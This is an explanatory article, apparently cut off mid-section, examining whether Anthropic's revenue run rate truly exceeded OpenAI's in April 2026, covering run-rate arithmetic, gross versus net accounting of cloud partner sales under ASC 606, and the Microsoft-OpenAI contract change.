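# Whether Anthropic's revenue really passed OpenAI's in April 2026

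## The two figures of April 2026 and what a revenue run rate is

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the older of the two and for years had far higher revenue. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion. A run rate is a company's recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI had said six days earlier that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year at that pace. Journalists compared the two figures and concluded that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. On 10 April Albergotti (2026) disagreed in an article for the news site Semafor, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, writing that the two companies count sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft differently and that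 OpenAI was probably still ahead.

Investors had reason to care because Anthropic apparently had higher sales than OpenAI but was valued at less than half as much. They had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

### Anthropic's statement of 6 April

Anthropic (2026) gave the $30 billion figure in the third paragraph of an announcement about a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom. The deal was for several gigawatts of computing capacity, starting in 2027, on AI chips that Google designs. Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts in a related filing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom*. To show how fast demand was growing, Anthropic wrote that its run rate had "now surpassed $30 billion", compared with about $9 billion when 2025 ended. It also said the number of business customers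 spending more than $1 million a year, again at an annualized pace, had grown from over 500 in February to over 1,000.

Anthropic had just made its largest computing commitment so far, so it had an obvious interest in showing that it could pay. Broadcom, a supplier, told its shareholders that Anthropic's use of the new capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being declared a supply-chain risk, a label it had warned could cost it billions in revenue.

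None of this makes the figure wrong, but Anthropic gave it as a growth number in a press release, with little detail. The company did not name a month, report revenue for any completed period, or separate direct sales from sales through cloud companies. It also did not mention OpenAI, and it was the press that compared the two companies.

### OpenAI's $2 billion a month, and the other figure of $25 billion

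OpenAI (2026) published its revenue figure on 31 March, in the announcement of a $122 billion funding round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion of that money from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The announcement says, "We are now generating $2B in revenue per month." That sentence doesn't say "more than", and it gives no decimal place or annual total. Other people calculated the $24 billion annual figure by multiplying the monthly one by 12.

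The older figure, OpenAI's $25 billion, comes from The Information, a subscription technology news outlet. It reported on 4 March that OpenAI's annualized revenue (another name for a run rate) had topped that amount at the end of February, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. It attributed the February figure to one unnamed person and the year-end figure to two. Reuters relayed the report the same day in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (Parashuraman, 2026), but said it could not verify it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

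The Information used both figures for OpenAI's revenue within hours of Anthropic's announcement. In its evening briefing, it converted $2 billion a month into "implicitly $24 billion" and wrote that Anthropic had now passed OpenAI. In a companion column, it compared Anthropic's $30 billion with OpenAI's $25 billion from late February and wrote that Anthropic was "likely" ahead, even after allowing for differences in how the two companies account for cloud sales. Anthropic's apparent lead was therefore $6 billion using the first OpenAI figure, or $5 billion using the second.

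Rounding explains most of why the figure was lower at the end of March than at the end of February, even though the company was growing. A run rate of $25 billion is $2.08 billion a month, which a press release would round to $2 billion.

Rounding may not explain the whole difference between $24 billion and $25 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, an average of $1.9 billion a month. If January only matched the year-end pace of about $1.78 billion and February brought in $2.08 billion, March would have had to fall to about $1.84 billion to give the quarterly total. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the $25 billion reflected the pace in the last days of February, or that it included something the quarterly accounts leave out. The $24 billion is better supported because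 OpenAI itself stated the monthly figure behind it. Both figures are below the $30 billion in the headline comparison.

### Run rate and recognized revenue

The usual way to calculate a run rate is to multiply the most recent month's revenue by 12, as the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) explains when discussing Anthropic's announcements. In a second post, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's own formula, which treats metered sales and subscriptions separately but is nearly equivalent. OpenAI annualizes its sales in a roughly similar way, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), so the two sides do not disagree about the multiplication.

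Recognized revenue is the revenue a company records for a completed period under accounting rules. The company records it as it delivers the service, not when it receives the cash. If a customer pays in January for a year's subscription, the company recognizes one twelfth of the payment each month.

If a company's sales are flat, its run rate equals its revenue over the past twelve months. At $2 billion a month, both are $24 billion. If sales instead grow by 10% every month and reach $2 billion in the latest one, the run rate is still $24 billion, but revenue over the twelve months is only about $15 billion because the earlier months were smaller. The gap is wider when growth is faster.

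The real gaps in April 2026 were of this kind:

- **OpenAI.** Its revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, by the reported figures that Garfinkle (2026) collected in Fortune. Take away the first quarter of 2025 (about $1.9 billion, if the first-quarter figure for 2026 was triple the year before), add the $5.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026, and the year to the end of March comes to about $17 billion. The run rate was $24 billion.
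- **Anthropic.** Its revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported from the company's later prospectus. The first quarter of 2026 added $4.73 billion, according to documents that Fortune (2026) described. The first quarter of 2025 has to come off, and it was small: Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives $1.16 billion for the whole first half of that year. The year to the end of March 2026 therefore comes to about $9 billion. The run rate was over $30 billion.

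OpenAI's revenue over the previous twelve months was still nearly twice Anthropic's on the day Anthropic supposedly passed it. The April headlines could still be right, because they compared the companies' current pace. But a casual reader might take them to mean that Anthropic had earned $30 billion in a year and OpenAI $24 billion, which is false.

A run rate also isn't a forecast, and these companies' later revenue has exceeded what their run rates implied. Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have meant $4.5 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 if sales had stayed level, but the company recorded $16.3 billion.

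Complaints about the measure are common. In the same briefing that declared Anthropic the leader, The Information complained that quoting monthly or annualized revenue was "getting old" and was not quite what investors need to know. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* calls a run rate a snapshot and contrasts it with audited annual revenue. Willison defends Anthropic's numbers against people who don't believe them at all. He argues that the company put them in its fundraising announcements, where lying to investors would be securities fraud, and knew that a public filing would eventually expose any false figures. This is a good argument, but it applies better to the figures announced with funding rounds, which were Anthropic's run rates of $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May and OpenAI's $2 billion a month. Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate with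 a computing deal.

A run rate can mislead even when the monthly revenue is accurate, because multiplying by 12 also multiplies whatever was unusual about the month. Willison repeats an anonymously sourced Axios story about a business that spent half a billion dollars in one month after it failed to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. Annualized, that spending comes to $6 billion, which equals the difference between $24 billion and $30 billion. The story dates from late May and nothing connects it to the April figure, but it gives an idea of how much one customer's unusual month could move a run rate.

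### What the two companies sell

Such a bill is possible because much of the business is metered. The companies charge business customers for each token that a language model reads or writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI said its interface for software developers handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March. Unlike a subscriber on a flat monthly plan, a customer who pays by the token can spend ten times as much in one month as in the last.

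Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. Its products include the Claude models, a programming tool called Claude Code, and an assistant for other office work called Cowork. Claude Code alone had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, and an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest cause of the company's growth.

OpenAI relies more on consumers. In March, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, and OpenAI had begun to sell advertising. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* lists subscription prices of $8, $20 and $200 a month. Business customers supplied a little over 40% of revenue, and OpenAI expected them to supply as much as consumers by the end of the year. It also has its own programming tool, Codex.

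Both companies sell their models directly and through cloud partners. A cloud partner (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) sells the models to its own customers, collects the payment and keeps a cut. Claude was available through all three in April, and Anthropic said no other leading model was. OpenAI's best-known partner is Microsoft. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, so a purchase of the same size can add more to Anthropic's run rate than to OpenAI's.

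### Larger on what basis, and on what date?

The date matters because Anthropic was growing so quickly. It announced a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February. By 3 March the rate was above $19 billion, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). It rose another $11 billion in the next five weeks, or more than $2 billion a week. A month-old figure for OpenAI is therefore badly out of date for comparison with Anthropic's, even though OpenAI was growing much more slowly.

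| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | |
| End of February to 3 March | over $19 billion | over $25 billion |
| 31 March | | $24 billion ($2 billion × 12) |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | |

On these figures, OpenAI led by about $6 billion at the start of March, and Anthropic led by about $6 billion at the start of April. Anthropic would have passed OpenAI at some point in those five weeks if the companies had counted their sales the same way, but they counted partner sales differently. Whether Anthropic had passed OpenAI by 6 April therefore depends on how much of Anthropic's $6 billion lead remains once both companies' partner sales are counted the same way, and on OpenAI's run rate on that day rather than a week or a month earlier.

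## How each company books tokens sold through a cloud provider

When a business spends $100 on Claude tokens through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's share as a sales and marketing expense. When the same business spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI records only the share that Microsoft passes on to it. That share was $20 until the two companies changed their contract on 27 April 2026. *Anthropic's Revenue Math Comes Into Focus* (Muppidi, 2026) described both policies in The Information on 24 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate. Albergotti's sources described the same split in April.

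Accountants call Anthropic's method the gross basis and OpenAI's the net basis. According to Muppidi, both companies annualize metered sales by multiplying the last four weeks by 13. A $100 sale in those weeks therefore adds $1,300 to Anthropic's run rate if made through Amazon, or $260 to OpenAI's if made through Azure.

About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud partners. Reuters obtained the company's confidential prospectus in September. According to 龙's summary of the figures for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, sales through Amazon and Google were 11% of revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the share from cloud marketplaces at 48% for the first half of 2026.

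### How much the partner keeps

If Anthropic switched to OpenAI's method, it would record about $84 of a $100 sale rather than $20, because its partners keep much less of each sale than Microsoft did. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them roughly $351 million, by Reuters' calculation, or 16 cents per dollar of sales.

Switching to the net basis would cut Anthropic's revenue from a $100 partner sale by 16%, while switching to the gross basis would make OpenAI's revenue from a $100 Azure sale five times as high. When both companies are put on one basis, the totals therefore depend heavily on which company is restated.

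The shares probably differ so much because the partners do different amounts of the work. Microsoft runs the Azure service itself, so it presumably has to pay for the computers that run the model out of its $80. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to buying $54.6 billion of hosting and computing, which it has to pay for out of what it keeps.

The choice of method doesn't change a company's profit. Anthropic has $84 left whether it records $100 and subtracts Amazon's $16 or records only $84. But the method does change the gross margin, which is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. If running the model for this customer costs $40, Anthropic's gross profit on the gross basis is $60 on revenue of $100, a margin of 60%. Amazon's $16 doesn't reduce that margin because Anthropic records it with marketing costs, which are subtracted after gross profit.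 On the net basis, gross profit is $44 on revenue of $84, a margin of about 52%. The difference in methods therefore distorts comparisons of the two companies' gross margins as well as their revenue.

### The principal-and-agent test

ASC 606, the US accounting standard on revenue from contracts with customers, determines how much of a sale a company must record as revenue when another company is involved. A seller that has promised to provide the service itself is a principal and records the full price, while one that has promised only to arrange for someone else to provide it is an agent and records its fee.

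A hotel that sells a $100 room through a booking website will usually record $100 in revenue and treat the website's $15 commission as an expense, while the website will record $15. The hotel records the full price because it has the room and must provide it to the guest, even if the guest found and paid for it on the website.

The test turns on control. A principal controls the service before the customer gets it, meaning that it can decide how the service is used and can obtain substantially all of the remaining benefit from it. This is fairly simple to apply to a shop that owns the shoes on its shelves. It is harder to apply to tokens, because the model produces them at the moment of delivery and nobody owns a stock of them beforehand. For difficult cases, the standard has three indicators of control:

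- **Responsibility for delivery.** A principal is the company mainly responsible for providing what the customer was promised, which usually includes making sure that it is acceptable.
- **Inventory risk.** A principal often buys the product, or commits to buying it, before it has a customer, and loses money if no customer appears.
- **Freedom to set the price.** A principal usually decides what the customer pays, though an agent sometimes has a say too.

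These three indicators are evidence about control, so meeting two of them doesn't automatically make a company the principal. Collecting the customer's money is not one of the indicators. Older US rules also included who would bear the loss if the customer didn't pay, but the current indicators don't.

Both companies can also be principals. For example, a shoe manufacturer sells to a shop at a wholesale price, the shop sells to the public at a higher price, and each records the full amount of its own sale. If Amazon bought tokens from Anthropic and resold them as its own product, Amazon would be Anthropic's customer and Anthropic would record the wholesale price, about $84 in this example. The dispute over Anthropic's accounting is therefore partly about whether the business spending the $100 is Anthropic's customer or Amazon's.

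### Anthropic's case for being the principal

Anthropic regards that business as its own customer because, according to its prospectus, Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service. A person familiar with the arrangements told Muppidi that the cloud partners are merely distributors and do not control the delivery of Claude. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept the gross treatment in the S-1, the registration statement it made public in October.

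If Anthropic does set the price, it has a good case for meeting that indicator. On responsibility for delivery, the most useful detail is in the prospectus's warning about unpaid bills. Anthropic told investors that a dispute or delay at Amazon or Google could hurt its cash flow even where it has a direct contract with the customer. Such a contract is good evidence that Anthropic, not the cloud partner, has promised the service, but it is less clear how many partner sales have one.

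Inventory risk is harder to judge. Anthropic takes a real risk with its $54.6 billion of computing commitments, because it must pay whether or not customers come. But these commitments are only weak evidence that Anthropic is the principal, because computing capacity isn't the same as the tokens a particular customer buys, and Anthropic also uses the capacity for its direct customers and its research.

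The best argument on the other side concerns the customer relationship. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, told Axios that the question is largely who controls that relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Amazon and Google have a fair claim to control it. They had many of these customers before Anthropic did, and Anthropic tells investors that it uses the partners' sales networks to reach existing customers. The partners also send the bills. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier.

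Who bills the customer matters little under ASC 606, though, and a booking website can have just as close a relationship with a hotel's guests. Anthropic's position looks reasonable on the known facts, but it would look weaker if the contracts made Amazon or Google responsible to the customer when Claude fails, or let them set their own prices. The reported figures don't show whether the contracts do either. They also combine Amazon and Google into one average and leave out Microsoft, so any one partner may keep more or less than the 16 cents.

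### OpenAI's case for treating Microsoft as the principal

A person who described the relationship to Muppidi said OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure because Microsoft directly controls the service through which customers use the models and, in March, had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property.

Both reasons concern control. A company that buys OpenAI's models on Azure is buying a Microsoft service, which Microsoft runs under a license, so Microsoft seems to be responsible for delivering it. Microsoft also takes the risk of building data centers before it knows how many customers will want them. Neither reason Muppidi reports involves price, and OpenAI's public description of the contract does not cover who sets it.

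OpenAI supplies the technology for Microsoft's sales but doesn't arrange them, so it isn't an agent in the sense that a booking website is. Its $20 looks more like the royalty an author gets on each copy of a book. If the publisher sells $100 worth of books, the author's income is only the royalty.

OpenAI therefore probably had little choice about using the net basis, although Axios reports that OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. If Microsoft controls the Azure service, ASC 606 does not allow OpenAI to record the full $100. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has to record the full amount if it controls the service that its partners sell. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon differ from OpenAI's with Microsoft, so OpenAI's net figure on Azure is not evidence that Anthropic should use the net basis at Amazon.

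Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that accounting is "more of an art than a science". McKenna says that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and on the arguments their staff make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews the accounts of companies that want to sell shares to the public.

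Other observers agree that both methods are within the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* adds that Anthropic's revenue probably looks higher than it would under OpenAI's method. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, called both positions defensible and expected the SEC to look closely at the question. Patience also described the two companies' partner sales as "economically similar". That is harder to accept, because one company keeps about $84 of a $100 sale and the other kept $20, so the sales were worth very different amounts to them however they booked them.

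McKenna warns against reading too much into the difference. Even when two revenue figures are both correct under US rules, the larger one may not belong to the company whose customers spend more. The difference also doesn't show that Anthropic is doing anything improper.

### The two payments between Microsoft and OpenAI

People often confuse two payments between OpenAI and Microsoft because both were 20%. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under the companies' wider agreement. Muppidi reports that OpenAI counts the payment from Microsoft as revenue and does not deduct its payment to Microsoft.

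The table shows $100 of customer spending in three cases, under the terms in force when Anthropic made its April announcement.

| | Claude through Amazon or Google | OpenAI's models through Azure | ChatGPT bought from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| AI company records as revenue | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| Cloud company's part | about $16 | $80 | $20 |
| Left for the AI company | about $84 | $20 | $80 |

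When OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly, it records the whole payment as revenue and treats Microsoft's share as a cost, much as Anthropic does with Amazon's share of a sale through Amazon. OpenAI records net revenue only when Microsoft is the seller. Anthropic has no agreement to share all its revenue with any cloud company, and pays its partners only for the sales they make.

OpenAI's $24 billion run rate already includes everything it pays to Microsoft. The only amount to add back is the 80% of Azure sales that Microsoft kept. Someone who has heard that "Microsoft takes 20%" might assume that the $24 billion is what remains after Microsoft's share, and divide it by 0.8. This mistake can look convincing because the result is exactly $30 billion, the same as Anthropic's figure.

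OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give some idea of how large those Azure sales were. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, $303 million came from Microsoft. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, Azure customers spent about $1.5 billion on OpenAI's models that year, and about $1.2 billion of it never appeared in OpenAI's revenue. This estimate is rough because the figures don't show what Microsoft was paying for. Some of the $303 million may have been unrelated to Azure sales, since Microsoft also built its AI assistant, Copilot, on OpenAI's technology (Associated Press, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step*, 2026).

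### The contract change of 27 April 2026

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. OpenAI (2026) listed the new terms on its website:

- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a limit on the total.
- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
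- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, though they will normally appear on Azure first.

The first and last of these were a trade. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI for the ones it resells on its cloud. OpenAI gave up the income from Azure so that it could sell through Microsoft's competitors, above all Amazon.

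OpenAI's list refers to "the same percentage" without giving it, so the 20% figure still comes from press reports. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* notes that the companies also did not specify the limit on OpenAI's payments. Reaching that limit would raise OpenAI's profit but not change its revenue, because OpenAI does not deduct these payments from its revenue.

The end of Microsoft's payments lowers OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI used to record $20 when a customer spent $100 on its models through Azure, and under the new terms it records nothing. The effect on its run rate is uncertain. Microsoft's payments of $303 million in 2025 suggest a small loss, though Azure sales may have grown a lot since. The loss could be much larger, because Albergotti's source put the revenue that OpenAI leaves out at up to $8 billion a year. If all of that was Microsoft's 80% of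 Azure sales, OpenAI's 20% was up to $2 billion a year.

The change does not affect the April comparison, because OpenAI's $2 billion a month, its earlier $25 billion run rate and its first-quarter revenue all date from before it, when OpenAI was still recording its 20% from Azure. OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 covers nearly four weeks under the old terms and about nine under the new ones, if the new terms applied from the day of the announcement. Growth measured from March to a later month will look slower than it was, because the March figure includes Azure income that the later one lacks.

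The change also removes the easiest way to gross up OpenAI's revenue, which means restating it as if OpenAI had counted partner sales in full. For months before the change, someone who knew how much OpenAI received from Azure could multiply it by five to get what customers had spent. For later months, that calculation gives zero however much Azure customers spend, and only Microsoft would have the actual figure. It is also harder to argue that those sales should count as OpenAI's, because OpenAI no longer gets a share of them.

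Sales through Amazon could instead raise OpenAI's reported revenue. Muppidi wrote in March that it was not yet clear how OpenAI would account for them. If OpenAI sets the price and is responsible for the service, it could be the principal and record the full amount, as Anthropic does. If Amazon controls the service, OpenAI would record only the part it receives. If OpenAI is the principal, a customer who moved $100 of spending from Azure to Amazon would raise OpenAI's revenue from that spending from zero to $100, even though the customer's total spending stayed the same.

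## The case that Anthropic had passed OpenAI

Anthropic's announced run rate was 25% higher than OpenAI's if OpenAI stood at $24 billion, and 20% higher if it stood at $25 billion. Some writers thought this settled the matter. SaaStr, a website for software founders and investors, wrote that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI, months before August, when the research group Epoch AI had estimated it would. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026), a column published a week after the announcement, agreed and added that Anthropic had done it "with far fewer users than ChatGPT". Only about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a subscription, so the difference in users is less surprising than it sounds.

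The Axios column took both run rates at face value and did not mention how the companies counted revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* was more careful and said Anthropic could be slightly ahead, but the numbers weren't directly comparable. The Information made a better case than any of these because its reporter already knew how the two companies booked their cloud sales.

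### The Information's judgement

In The Information's column on the evening of Anthropic's announcement, Sri Muppidi, who had described both accounting policies in March, judged Anthropic "likely" to be ahead despite the accounting difference because of its growth. In mid-December, Anthropic had projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, and it was now on course to get there about eight months early. It had already beaten a more conservative year-end goal of $28 billion.

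Muppidi had been much less bullish in March, when OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion. Muppidi wrote in The Information then that it "isn't unfathomable" to imagine Anthropic catching up "over the next year or so". Between the two columns, the accounting policies stayed the same but Anthropic's run rate rose by $11 billion, which apparently changed Muppidi's mind.

For the April judgement to be right, the accounting difference had to be less than the $5 billion between Anthropic's $30 billion and OpenAI's $25 billion. If OpenAI had kept growing by about 8% a month for the five weeks after the end of February, it would have reached roughly $27 billion, cutting Anthropic's lead to about $3 billion. But OpenAI had just announced revenue of $2 billion a month, which suggests a lower figure, so Muppidi may have overstated OpenAI's revenue by using $25 billion. "Likely"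 seems a fair word for a lead of this size, though other headlines made the stronger claim that Anthropic had "passed" OpenAI.

Martin Peers, who wrote that evening's briefing for The Information, accepted the simple comparison of $30 billion with $24 billion and focused on what it meant for investors. If Anthropic had more revenue but investors valued it at $380 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, OpenAI looked overvalued.

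Investors paid about 36 times run rate for OpenAI and about 27 times for Anthropic, whose run rate was $14 billion when they agreed to the $380 billion valuation in February. Dividing that valuation by Anthropic's April run rate gives a multiple of only about 13, which makes the gap look much larger than it was.

The valuation argument also doesn't depend on whether Anthropic had passed OpenAI. Even if Anthropic's run rate had been only $22 billion on OpenAI's accounting, $380 billion would still have been a low price compared with OpenAI's. The gap could equally have meant that Anthropic was undervalued. Investors seem to have decided that it was, because by 1 June they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or about 21 times its May run rate of $47 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, Fortune). Peers had a good point about prices, but the prices aren't evidence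 of which company had more revenue on 6 April.

### The argument from pace

Anthropic was adding several times as much to its run rate each week as OpenAI was, and its weekly gains were getting larger.

| Company and period | Change in run rate | Average gain per week |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 to 12 February | $9 billion to $14 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 12 February to 3 March | $14 billion to $19 billion | about $1.8 billion |
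| Anthropic, 3 March to 6 April | $19 billion to $30 billion | about $2.3 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 to end of February | $21.4 billion to $25 billion | about $0.4 billion |

Anthropic's gains continued an older trend. In its February funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years.

At the end of February, OpenAI's run rate was nearly four times what it had been a year earlier, which would be extraordinary growth at almost any other company of its size. Anthropic's run rate grew about 14-fold over the same period.

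The choice of accounting method hardly affects this argument. Counting partner sales in full raises Anthropic's latest revenue figures, but it raises the earlier ones too. As long as the partners' share of sales stays about the same, as it did between 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's percentage growth is nearly the same either way. A difference in bookkeeping therefore can't explain a run rate that more than tripled in just over three months.

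*Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune profile published on 2 December, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it "maybe even the most likely world" that the company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic's run rate was then approaching $10 billion, though Amodei didn't think revenue could keep growing tenfold every year.

This forecast was bolder than Anthropic's own projections from the same month. At the projected $32 billion, Anthropic would have been ahead at the end of 2026 only if OpenAI's revenue had grown by less than half that year, and it had just roughly tripled. Amodei either expected OpenAI's growth to slow sharply or expected Anthropic to exceed its projections.

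Garfinkle called the forecast "prophetic" in June. Later that month, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said he had watched the growth curve and expected Anthropic to have the most revenue of any AI company at about that time. He added, "And indeed it has happened." He may well have been right by then, but he didn't say when it happened. Anthropic's run rate rose by another $17 billion between the April announcement and May, so his claim is much easier to defend in June than it would have been on 6 April.

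The argument from pace has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether Anthropic had already passed OpenAI or was only about to. If Anthropic's run rate rose steadily between 3 March and 6 April, it reached $25 billion around 21 March. On the stated figures, its lead was then only about two weeks old when it made the announcement, and a large enough accounting correction would move the crossing past 6 April. With a correction of $8 billion, the most that Albergotti's source suggested, Anthropic would have been $2 billion behind on the day of its announcement and, at the pace in the table, would have caught up about a week later.

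### The customers

Anthropic's supporters could also point to its business customers. The number spending more than $1 million a year had doubled since February to over 1,000, up from a dozen two years before that month's funding round. Eight of the ten largest American companies on Fortune's list were customers. The number of businesses spending over $100,000 annually had grown sevenfold in a year, and business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled in the first six weeks of 2026.

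These numbers make the growth easier to believe, because it seems to have come from many companies rather than one very large customer. But they are not independent evidence of how much revenue Anthropic had. When customers spend twice as much, more of them cross the $1 million line. Anthropic's run rate and its count of large customers both roughly doubled between 12 February and 6 April, as one would expect if both came from the same sales records. The count also supports only a very low minimum, since 1,000 customers at $1 million each would account for $1 billion of the $30 billion run rate.

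Evidence about both companies' customers is more useful. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), businesses split their spending 60/40 in OpenAI's favor in early December and evenly by early January, and by mid-March the balance had moved towards Anthropic. Several executives at large companies told Axios that they didn't want to depend on a single model, so this spending could presumably move back.

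Kahn reported an earlier, smaller sign of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. In figures the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, Anthropic had $3.1 billion in revenue from its API, the interface through which software developers use its models, and OpenAI had $2.9 billion. If each company followed its usual accounting, Anthropic's figure included its cloud sales in full while OpenAI's left out most of what Azure customers paid, and that difference could account for the whole 7% lead.

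By April 2026 the lead in business sales was much larger. OpenAI got a little over 40% of its $2 billion a month from business customers, or about $10 billion a year. Adding the full $8 billion from Albergotti's source would raise that to about $18 billion. Anthropic would still have been ahead unless more than 40% of its $30 billion came from consumers, which is hard to believe because it sold mainly to businesses and programmers. The claim that Anthropic had passed OpenAI is therefore much safer for business sales than for total revenue.

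Even Albergotti, who had disputed the claim about total revenue, wrote later in April that Anthropic was winning among businesses, at least judging by revenue. The podcast host Jordan Wilson objected that this was "not yet backed by real data". Albergotti conceded in reply that revenue is a poor guide to which company will win in the long run (*Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, 2026). Albergotti had found that a $20 Claude subscription ran out quickly when used to build software, after which Anthropic charged extra, while OpenAI's Codex allowed more work before reaching its limits. If that experience was typical, part of Anthropic's revenue came from charging more for similar use, and OpenAI was giving up some revenue to attract users. This is a reason not to treat revenue as a measure of popularity, but it doesn't change how much revenue Anthropic had.

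### The argument that no correction is due

Muppidi allowed for the accounting difference, but a bolder version of the case does not. If Anthropic is the principal in its partner sales, the customer's full payment is Anthropic's revenue and the partner's cut is a selling expense. Similarly, a company that pays its own salespeople a $16 commission on a $100 order records $100 in revenue.

The same reasoning applies to the objection that OpenAI's figure is too low. If Microsoft is the principal in Azure sales, the 80% it kept was never OpenAI's revenue. In that case, both companies have counted their revenue correctly, and Anthropic is ahead by $30 billion to $24 billion.

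Subtracting the cloud partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue but not from OpenAI's would also be unfair. OpenAI's $24 billion, though called "net", still includes its 20% payment to Microsoft, which comes to nearly $5 billion a year. Comparing what each company has left after paying its cloud partners means subtracting this payment too, which makes OpenAI's position worse.

This defense of Anthropic's bookkeeping is convincing if Anthropic's contracts do make it the principal. In that case, including Amazon's share does not by itself make the $30 billion inflated, and the April headlines were right in the sense that Anthropic's reported revenue, scaled up to a year, was larger than OpenAI's.

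Accounting rules are less helpful for comparing the two companies. They tell a company how to record its own contracts for a completed period, and no accounting standard defines a run rate. Anthropic could follow every rule and still have a figure that measures something different from OpenAI's. To work out which company's models customers were spending more on, a reader would also need to know how much Azure customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models.

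## The case that Anthropic had not yet passed OpenAI

In April few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have known how much customers were paying for OpenAI's models on Azure. On 10 April Albergotti reported in Semafor that OpenAI's run rate would be up to $8 billion higher if it counted partner sales in full. The figure came from someone who claimed to know roughly how much OpenAI was leaving out. Two days later Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high.

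Some publications mixed up these similar-sounding claims. Albergotti's $8 billion should be added to OpenAI's revenue, while Dresser's should be subtracted from Anthropic's.

### Semafor's article of 10 April

In an article only a few paragraphs long, Albergotti mentions "a debate in certain nerdier circles of the tech industry" about how to compare the two companies, and offers "at least part of the answer". Albergotti also warns that leaked revenue numbers hardly ever match what companies report once they go public, which presumably applies to the numbers in the article too.

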